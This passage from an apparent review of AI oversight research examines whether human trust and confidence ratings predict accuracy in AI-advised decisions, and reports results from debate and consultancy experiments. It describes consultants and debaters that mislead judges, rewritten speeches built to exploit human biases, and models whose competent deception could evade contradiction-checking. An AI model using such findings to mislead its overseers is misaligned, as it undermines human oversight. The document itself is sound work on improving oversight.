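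Questionnaires are quick and cheap, and Vereschak and colleagues add that participants may feel more at ease reporting their state of mind on a screen than to an interviewer. Trust is also an attitude, so asking people about it is the most direct way to measure it. A company that wants to know whether customers will keep using its product may care more about their attitude than any single decision.

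Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, examined six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Most treated trust as an attitude or as a predictor of whether people would adopt the system. Only one exposed people to the AI's mistakes and then measured whether they relied on it less.

Sometimes there is no correct answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives personal and moral advice as an example. Researchers can still count how often people change their minds, as Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a risk budget that experts had recommended for its flood barriers. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of the participants who had first approved the budget,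 between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Because the scenario was designed to have no right answer, the result shows that the assistant influenced decisions but not whether it improved them.

A missing ground truth is a much weaker excuse in an oversight experiment, where the experimenter normally knows the answers.

### What a trust questionnaire captures

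*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes a six-item trust survey. Participants rate on a seven-point scale whether the AI is a competent performer and whether they trust it, have confidence in its advice, can depend on it, can rely on it to behave consistently, and can rely on it to do its best. All six items are about the AI in general rather than any particular answer.

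The same study also had participants estimate how accurate the AI was. This is much more useful to an experimenter than a trust rating, because the estimate can be checked against the AI's actual accuracy. If participants guess 90% and the AI is right 75% of the time, they overestimate it by 15 points. An average trust score of 5.5 out of 7 has no correct value to compare it with. Vereschak and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether 3 or 4 on a single-question rating would be the appropriate amount of trust. Such ratings were used in 24 of the papers they reviewed.

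The most common definition in their survey describes trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means the person has something to lose. A patient who accepts serious side effects on a doctor's advice is trusting the doctor, while one who agrees to a harmless treatment may only be confident that it works. In many experiments, participants lose nothing or only a few cents if the AI is wrong, so their ratings may have little to do with what an overseer would feel before approving a system that could hurt people.

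Only 22 of the 83 papers define trust. The 32 papers with multi-question surveys used 21 different questionnaires, and 19 of them altered the original, for instance by dropping questions or changing words. Eight of those 19 did not report what they had changed, and none tested whether the altered version still measured the same thing. The most popular questionnaire, which 11 papers used, includes five questions about distrust and reverses their scores. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although many researchers now think a person can feel both towards the same system.

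A questionnaire can also score well on standard quality statistics without predicting people's decisions well. Researchers usually report internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The scales in Yazan and colleagues' experiment scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a common index with a maximum of 1, which is very good. High consistency means only that the items measure something in common. To find out whether that has much to do with people's decisions, researchers have to compare the ratings with the decisions.

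### Counting decisions instead of ratings

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) inferred trust from behaviour instead of questionnaires, because earlier work had suggested that ratings are an unreliable guide to trust and because behaviour is what affects the outcome. They measured how often participants' final answers matched the AI's and how often participants switched to the AI. They considered switching the stricter test because it excludes cases where participants agreed with the AI from the start.

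The 72 participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their prediction or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people. Participants gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

The participants who saw this confidence figure switched to the AI's answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. They were therefore relying on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, as designers of such displays hope. But their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

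Zhang and colleagues suggest that the people and the AI found the same cases hard. Most participants already agreed with the AI when it was confident, so being more willing to switch changed few answers. Participants did no better than the AI when it was unsure, so rejecting its advice didn't help. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions and could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

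Behavioural measures avoid the problems of questionnaires, but studies still need a separate measure of correctness. Vereschak and colleagues advise against simply calling behavioural measures "trust", because people also follow advice for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues collected no trust ratings, so their experiment can't show whether ratings would have predicted the switching.

### Two experiments about food

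Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared ratings directly with performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation. For half of the pictures, it justified the recommendation with four photographs of similar meals, which the researchers called an inductive explanation because participants had to work out the pattern themselves. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised, which the researchers called a deductive explanation.

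The 65 people who saw both kinds trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs, with average ratings of 3.68 and 3.44 on a five-point scale. When they had to choose, 65% said they trusted the ingredient-listing AI more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it. Accuracy over all 24 pictures was about the same with both. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with ingredient lists. The researchers repeated the experiment with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

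The published averages give rough estimates of the other measures. Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs, and they also agreed with it more often, about 74% of the time against 68%. But they were better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones when it showed photographs, with a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1 against 0.8.

In another comparison from the same experiment, trust and accuracy rose together. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17) and were also more accurate (74% against 68%). Reporting only this comparison would have made trust look like a good guide to performance. Together, the two results suggest that trust ratings sometimes move with accuracy and sometimes don't, and that researchers can't tell which is happening from the ratings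 alone.

The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment with 183 participants, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* used much the same pictures and explanations but asked people to predict what the AI would decide. These participants trusted the photographs more, and 62% preferred the AI that showed them. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can skim it when making their own decision. In a third study, 11 people made real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants study the explanations more closely.

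Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a warning that the AI was unsure. In the others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing designs, participants had to request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

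On the questions that the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without the AI, 8% with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but accuracy over all questions was practically the same, at 57% against 56%. A study that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the effect of the forcing designs.

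Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants who reported more trust did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. They followed its wrong choice of ingredient more often, but not its correct choices significantly more often. Participants with a stronger preference for the system, measured by how much they would like to use it frequently, also did worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder more often chose the right ingredient on these questions.

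The paper concludes that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Its averages only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in preference could have been due to chance. The evidence is therefore better for differences between people than between designs. The correlations are also noisy, because each participant saw only three questions per design that the AI got wrong.

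A system's designer can also raise trust in the system without improving it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when the explanations they saw hid the bias than when the explanations revealed it.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trust ratings and acceptance of advice measure the same thing. The researchers asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw grades, exam results, some family background and an AI's prediction, which was correct for 11 of the students. Participants learned whether their own answers were correct only at the end, after filling in a trust questionnaire.

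The researchers deliberately made the AI about as accurate as the participants. They took this advice from a survey of experimental design in which Lai and colleagues warn that always following the AI becomes the obvious strategy if it is far better than people.

Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and switching, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. These two behavioural measures correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.70. Two questionnaires meant to measure the same attitude would normally have to correlate at 0.5 or 0.7, so Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but different.

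One reason agreement and trust differ is that someone who shares most of the AI's opinions will often agree with it, even without trusting it. That person may also come to trust the AI because its answers look right, although both could be making the same mistakes.

The experiment also compared two ways of giving advice. In the one-step version, participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the two-step version, they gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction. Participants in the two-step version accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions, whether or not they saw explanations. Overall, trust didn't differ between the two versions. Among people who saw explanations, trust was higher in the two-step version (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5), and among those who saw none it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25). Researchers who used only the questionnaire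 might therefore have recommended the two-step version with explanations, and would have missed the increase in over-reliance.

This also conflicts with the food experiment, where one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance had people give their own answer first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's advice. Their participants had no money at stake, but nobody has shown which difference between the experiments explains the conflicting results.

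People's backgrounds can also affect trust and reliance differently. Participants who thought they knew little about university life trusted the AI less than others, but relied on it just as much. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who reported more familiarity with AI rated the assistant's competence lower but were more likely to follow its arguments. Yazan and colleagues found that belief in the assistant's competence predicted who would reject the experts' budget, while emotional trust did not. But they measured trust after the decision, so some people may have rated the assistant highly because they had just taken its side.

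Studies of how people react to risk and error show a similar gap between stated trust and reliance. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants lowered their trust ratings when the AI's accuracy dropped, but reduced their reliance by less. In another of the six studies, higher risk changed people's stated trust more than their reliance.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI, which accounts for 18% of the variation. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the correlations within the separate explanation groups are all negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. The overall correlation can still be positive if the groups differ considerably in both average trust and average agreement. If they don't, someone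 may have reversed a scale during the analysis. Until that is clear, the 0.425 is weak evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives exactly the same coefficients but calls the rating "subjective reliance" instead of trust, so a reader could mistake one result for two findings about different things.

### When trust does predict the next decision

The best support for trust ratings comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), in which people rated their trust after every case instead of once at the end. The researchers could therefore check whether a rating predicted the next decision. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a description of their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final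 decision, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. These figures cover only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. Each group had only 20 doctors, and the AI was right 71% of the time, so the figures for wrong diagnoses come from fairly few decisions. The laypeople showed the same pattern.

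Across the three versions of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level and then correlated the trust levels with the average switching rate in each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, which tends to make the correlation higher.

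Suppose people switch 20% of the time when their trust is 0, 24% when it is 1, and so on up to 60% when it is 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each level. The group averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But the correlation between trust and individual decisions, each recorded as switch or no switch, is only 0.26. Average switching rises steadily with trust, but knowing someone's trust rating only slightly helps predict whether they will switch on a particular decision.

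The experiments also differ in ways that could make the link stronger in one than in the other. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust just before the decision in question, and they had just seen whether the AI was right. Spillner and colleagues' participants got no feedback and gave one set of ratings for all 15 decisions.

Frequent trust ratings can be useful even if they are weak evidence of accuracy. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used them to decide when to intervene. When trust fell below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer, and when trust rose above 8, it added reasons why it might be wrong. Each method reduced the errors it targeted and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20% in the cases where it applied. Giving the same explanations every time worked less well, and the doctors became less accurate when the AI always argued for its own diagnosis.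 Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance.

An oversight protocol could use trust ratings in the same way, for example by asking for a second review when a judge's trust becomes very high. The developer would still have to measure accuracy to know whether the second review helped. Judges would probably have to keep giving ratings, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably estimate people's trust from their behaviour alone.

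### Why trust can predict reliance without predicting accuracy

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a participant's trust in the AI could not predict whether its next answer was right, because the AI's earlier successes and failures had no effect on the next case. For each case, the researchers drew a probability at random and used it to set the chance that the AI would be correct. Trust could affect how willing participants were to accept an answer, but it couldn't help them choose which answers to accept.

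If trust only makes judges accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, its relationship with accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that, on two-choice questions, more trusting judges accept both correct and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they gain 7.5 points of accuracy from the correct answers and lose 2.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 5 points. If it is right half the time, the gain and loss cancel out. If it is right 40% of the time, they lose 2 points overall.

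An experimenter can therefore produce a positive, zero or negative correlation between trust and accuracy by choosing the questions. In assigned consultancy, where the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, this kind of trust would have no effect on accuracy. In ordinary use, with an AI that is nearly always right, the people who trust it most would tend to be the most accurate, even if they never checked its answers.

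The negative correlation that Buçinca and colleagues found is unsurprising for the same reason. On questions the AI gets wrong, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will make them less accurate. A more informative result is that trusting participants were not significantly more likely to accept the AI's correct choices, so the experiment gives no evidence that trust had a benefit to offset their errors.

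To test whether judges who trust the AI more have better or worse judgment, researchers must compare each judge's trust with their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This requires measuring how often each judge accepts correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with enough wrong AI answers per judge to estimate the second rate. The students' experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of trust on overall accuracy. In the two-step version, participants were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and the AI was right 73% of the time, so a participant with average accuracy would have gained only 6 percentage points by always following the AI.

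### A tally of the direct tests

The table lists six experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and answered at least one question about trust. In all six, the researchers compared the answers with how often people followed the AI or how often their decisions were correct. The fact-checking experiment has two reports but is counted once. The table excludes Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because it had no trust ratings, and experiments described here only through another paper.

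| Experiment | Trust and following the AI | Trust and being right |
|---|---|---|
| *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* | Not tested directly | The more trusted explanation led to more errors when the AI was wrong, with no difference overall |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Positive for the AI's wrong choice of ingredient, no significant link for its correct choice | Negative when the AI was wrong |
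| Srinivasan and Thomason | 0.80 to 0.95, between averages for each trust level | High trust led to more wrong acceptances, low trust to more wrong rejections |
| Spillner and colleagues | 0.25 | Not tested |
| *Show me the evidence* | 0.425 overall, negative within the groups | Not part of the comparison |
| Yazan and colleagues | Positive for trust in competence, not for emotional trust | No right answer |

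All five experiments that compared trust in the AI with following its advice found some positive relationship. In two, it held for only some measures, and in a third, it reversed within the groups. The three experiments that looked separately at the AI's wrong answers all found more errors where trust was higher.

These six experiments are too few to estimate how often trust and accuracy diverge across the field. Two come from largely the same research group, and researchers who collect both ratings and decisions are probably more likely than others to suspect a mismatch. The correlations also can't be averaged, because some are calculated across people, some across moments and one across explanations.

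The tally is more useful for interpreting a single study. If a paper reports only that a new protocol raised judges' trust, the protocol will most likely lead them to accept more of the AI's answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on which additional answers they accept, so a reader would need the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers.

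## Debate and consultancy: when a judge's confidence tracks the truth

Experiments on debate and consultancy usually record each judge's confidence as well as the verdict, so researchers can check whether confident verdicts are more often correct. The table covers four recent sets of experiments with human judges. In one set, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about detective stories. In most of these debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them more persuasive.

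| Study and protocol | Main outcome | Confidence collected | Did confidence and accuracy agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Accuracy, from 63.2% to 70.1% | Before and after, 0–100 | Yes. The Brier score improved too |
| Rahman and colleagues, assigned consultancy | Accuracy, from 61.4% to 60.0% | Before and after, 0–100 | No. Accuracy was flat and the Brier score got worse |
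| Carro and colleagues, debate | Accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% | Before and after, 0–100 | Mostly. Confident verdicts were right more often |
| Carro and colleagues, assigned consultancy | Accuracy, from 51.3% to 48.8% | Before and after, 0–100 | No. Confidence rose by 16 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Accuracy, 69% and 73% in the two groups | Before and after, as a probability | No. The group that deferred more had the better Brier score |
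| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | Accuracy, 73% and 74% in the two groups | Three times, as a probability | Only when the AI was right |
| Liu and colleagues, debate | Which side the judge chose (about 51% chose correctly) | After the verdict, 1–7 | No. The most confident judges were right less than half the time |

### The first debate experiments

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for competing answers to questions about long passages, and the arguments did not help them answer correctly. A second paper from the same year found that a second turn of argument didn't help either.

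Michael and colleagues got a much better result a year later with longer, interactive debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Skilled people wrote the arguments, so the comparison tested the protocol more than it tested AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters, also with a hidden story. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate.

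Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage it may not have elsewhere, because the judge learns something new from any genuine quotation. Most of the more recent experiments don't hide a story and instead use judges who know little about the subject or already believe something false about it.

### Debate improved both accuracy and confidence

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge COVID-19 claims. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 assigned consultancies, with GPT-4o as debater and consultant.

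Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, by about the same amount among sceptics and mainstream judges. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so they went from slightly worse than that baseline to slightly better. They were still overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

Some judges rated their confidence in their own answers below 40 on the 0–100 scale, which makes little sense as a probability on a true-or-false question. Some of the penalty in the Brier score therefore probably comes from judges using the scale in their own way. This can't easily explain why the score improved after debate and worsened after consultancy, because judges used the same scale in both and the starting scores were almost equal.

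Carro and colleagues asked judges questions about little-known technologies, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. The researchers recruited 507 judges over five experiments, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

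Judges' confidence after the debate also helped predict which verdicts were right. To test this, the researchers added judges who had read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, for a total of about 220 judges. These judges were right 61.3% of the time. Among the 28% who reported a confidence of 85 or more, 75% were right, compared with about 56% of the rest. A supervisor with limited time would therefore do better to recheck the less confident verdicts, although a quarter of the most confident ones were also wrong.

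The starting accuracy of 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly by design. About half of the judges held a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the wrong answer to each question followed from that belief. When a group starts below 50%, some of its improvement could come from people guessing again. The judges who had a consultant instead started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%. The two groups' final accuracies are 9 points apart, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in four with samples this small. The evidence that judges improved during debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up more accurate than judges with a consultant.

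Rahman and colleagues' comparison of the two protocols has a different weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They didn't know much more about the claims, since their accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher, but careful people may get more out of any discussion. Some of debate's final 10-point lead could come from these differences between the judges. Comparing the debates with the same 51 judges' consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

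### Consultancy made judges surer but no more accurate

Rahman and colleagues' judges were about as accurate after assigned consultancy (60.0%) as before it (61.4%). But the results differed greatly depending on whether the consultant was arguing for the right answer, so the small overall change does not mean the consultant had little influence.

| | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
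|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The consultant had a large effect in both cases, but the effects cancelled out because it argued for the right answer about half the time. Judges accepted 84% of its correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones. The paper says judges often resisted a consultant who contradicted them, but the counts don't really support this. When the consultant contradicted a judge who was right, the judge gave up the correct answer in 71 of 140 sessions.

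The Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, well above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 50%. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20 points in consultancy, where they had a single adviser, compared with 10 points in debate.

Carro and colleagues found the same pattern with different questions and a newer model. Average confidence among their 80 consultancy judges rose from 57 to 73, the largest increase among the protocols in which a judge worked alone, while accuracy fell slightly. If the ratings are read as probabilities, overconfidence grew from 6 points to 25 in the consultancy group and shrank from 17 points to 10 in the debate group. If confidence had been the outcome measure, consultancy would have ranked above debate.

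Discussion with other judges had a similar effect. After reading a debate, some of Carro and colleagues' participants talked it over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The group members had all read the same debate and had no new evidence to offer each other, though people may reasonably feel surer when others agree with them.

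Judges who start out unsure seem to gain the most from debate and lose the most from consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with an initial confidence of 40 or less were right 77% of the time after debate and 56% after consultancy. Of those who started with the right answer, 12% abandoned it during debate and 41% during consultancy. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains from debate among less confident judges, but the difference was only about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

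With AI judges, confidence sometimes moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. Carro and colleagues instructed several models to hold a false belief about the topic and then showed them the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while its average confidence fell from 94 to 88. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that debate made this judge worse. The judge was also still far too confident after the debate. Without any such instruction, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Human results are therefore a poor guide to how an AI judge will perform.

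### A better Brier score from deferring to the AI

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that the AI, an early GPT-3.5 model, was right 75% of the time, as an assistant in real use might be. The 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. One group talked freely with the AI before giving a final answer. The other group first read the AI's arguments for both answers.

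The group that saw no arguments deferred more to the AI. After the conversation, the odds they gave the AI's answer had risen about fivefold, compared with about threefold in the group that had read both arguments. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone. The group that had read both arguments was right 73% of the time and did clearly better on the questions the AI got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Yet the group that saw no arguments had the better Brier score, 0.329 against 0.376.

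Recchia and colleagues attribute this difference to the AI's accuracy. The two groups were similarly accurate, but one had more confidence in an AI that was usually right. The deferential judges in the hypothetical protocol X benefited in the same way once their AI was right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore warn that the difference may not appear under other conditions.

These Brier scores should not be compared with those of Rahman and colleagues. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers rather than just one, as in the original definition, which doubles the score on two-choice questions.

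The acceptance rates are easier to compare, and they are very similar. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. They failed to correct it about 63% of the time, the same rate as in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies. When the AI was right, they agreed with it about 82% of the time, compared with 84% in the consultancies. Overall accuracy was 71% in one experiment and 60% in the other, but participants in both were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and almost all of the gap comes from how often the AI was right.

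Even the 72 corrections overstate how well participants caught mistakes. In 20 of those conversations, the AI had switched to the correct answer by itself, so the participant may just have followed it. In 40 others, participants got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with more consistent models or ones that deceive competently. Most current models are far more consistent than GPT-3.5 was, so this warning probably applies already.

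### Web research raised confidence in wrong answers

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people do better with more time and independent sources. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and gave a final probability. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which the AI had written about its own answer.

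On average, twenty minutes of research brought participants closer to the truth. In the group without the list, it roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But it also raised their confidence in the AI's answer whether that answer was right or wrong. The average still improved because three out of four of the AI's answers were correct.

Over the whole procedure, people moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they weren't believing it blindly. But even the last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right, became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research.

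The list of points to check didn't help either. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study and two scored lower than nearly all, so the group is too small and varied to show whether seeing the AI's answer helps or hurts.

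Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may feel they have confirmed the conclusion too. That is plausible, but the questions could also be responsible. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on exactly the questions where the easily available sources mislead everyone, in which case people who had never seen its answer would also have become surer of the wrong option. Researchers could test this by asking a larger group without AI help to give probabilities before and after doing the same research.

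Overseers face the same practical problem under either explanation. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on an answer and reports being more confident in it, that increase in confidence does not show that the answer is right.

### Confident verdicts on detective stories

Liu and colleagues gave each of 369 people one debate to judge. In each debate, two AIs accused different suspects of a minor crime, such as the theft of a necklace, in a short mystery. The judges saw only the debate, not the story. The debaters could interpret the facts however they liked but could not invent any. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

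Only 72 people saw an ordinary debate. For the other 297, the researchers rewrote some of one side's speeches in a style intended to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side whose speeches were rewritten by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

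Judges' confidence didn't predict whether their verdicts were correct. The 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a scale of 1 to 7 were right less than half the time, and accuracy didn't rise with confidence across the rest of the scale. There was weak evidence that more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side.

Other self-reports were no better. Judges reported noticing biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Those who called themselves very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than everyone else did (48% of the time against 63%), but they were no more accurate, which makes sense because the manipulated side was right about half the time.

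The paper also reports that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), and presents this as an effect of speaking order. But the experiment used only four stories, and the real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second. The second pair may have been harder, and this design can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of speaking order.

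### Why the last two experiments disagree

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 75% of the most confident judges were right, compared with less than half in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Even with about 60 confident judges in the first experiment and 107 in the second, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap.

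The most obvious difference is that most of the detective debates were manipulated. But accuracy was about 51% in both the ordinary and the manipulated debates, because the manipulation helped the right side as often as the wrong one. For the same reason, the manipulation could have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy but could hardly have reversed it. If only manipulation made judges confident, about half of the confident judges would still have been right. If most confident judges had good reasons for their verdicts, an average shift of 8.6 points in either direction would not have outweighed those reasons.

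The ordinary debates would be a cleaner test, but only 21 of their judges gave a confidence of 6 or 7. With so few judges, the result could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. Manipulation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the rewriting moved at least one of the six towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Judges therefore saw particularly effective manipulations, which may influence them more than an ordinary AI debater's rhetoric would. Every manipulated debate passed this screening and no ordinary debate went through it, so the effect of the screening cannot be separated from the effect of the manipulation. The screening, like the manipulation, favoured the right and the wrong side equally.

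The difference in confidence scales is the easiest explanation to dismiss. The disagreement is about discrimination, which depends only on the order of the ratings, and a seven-point scale preserves most of that order. The most confident groups were also almost the same size, with 29% of Liu and colleagues' judges giving a rating of 6 or 7 and 28% of Carro and colleagues' judges giving 85 or more.

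Prior beliefs are a more serious possibility. Carro and colleagues asked about the real world, so some judges could already have known something relevant. Someone who remembers Concorde, for example, would be rightly confident that supersonic passenger flight existed. But nobody could have known in advance who took a fictional necklace. High confidence may have reflected knowledge in one experiment and only an impression of the arguments in the other. Liu and colleagues didn't ask for a verdict before the debate, so we can't tell from their data whether the debate made judges more or less accurate, or whether judges with a strong first impression ended up more confident.

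Carro and colleagues recorded confidence before and after the debate, so researchers could settle part of this by looking only at judges who were unsure beforehand and confident afterwards. If those judges were also right about 75% of the time, their confidence must have come largely from the debate. If they were right much less often, the link between confidence and accuracy came mostly from what judges already knew.

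The type of question may matter just as much. Mystery writers try to make an innocent person look guilty, and Liu and colleagues made the task harder by choosing as the rival suspect the innocent character whom most readers of the original story had suspected. In such a story, a judge can become confident because of evidence the writer planted to mislead. In the necklace story, for example, many judges focused on a guest with large pockets and overlooked the marks that the thief's heels had left in the carpet. Of the judges who cited physical evidence like those marks to explain their verdict, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the rest.

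The two kinds of debate also gave judges different material. Someone who argues that supersonic airliners never existed has to deny facts, and the opponent can name the aircraft and the year it entered service. In the detective debates, both sides could argue using only true statements, so the judge had to decide which facts mattered most. Refuting a lie is probably easier than showing that a true fact is irrelevant, and the case for debate depends on lies being easy to refute.

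Liu and colleagues have released their judges' responses, so anyone can check whether confidence rose with accuracy within each of the four stories. If it did in the two easier stories but fell as accuracy rose in the two harder ones, misleading questions would be the best explanation. Separating the other explanations would take a new experiment. Judges would give a verdict and a probability before each debate, see ordinary and manipulated debates on both kinds of question, and use the same scale throughout.

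## Checking the work of AI agents: confident reviewers and missed errors

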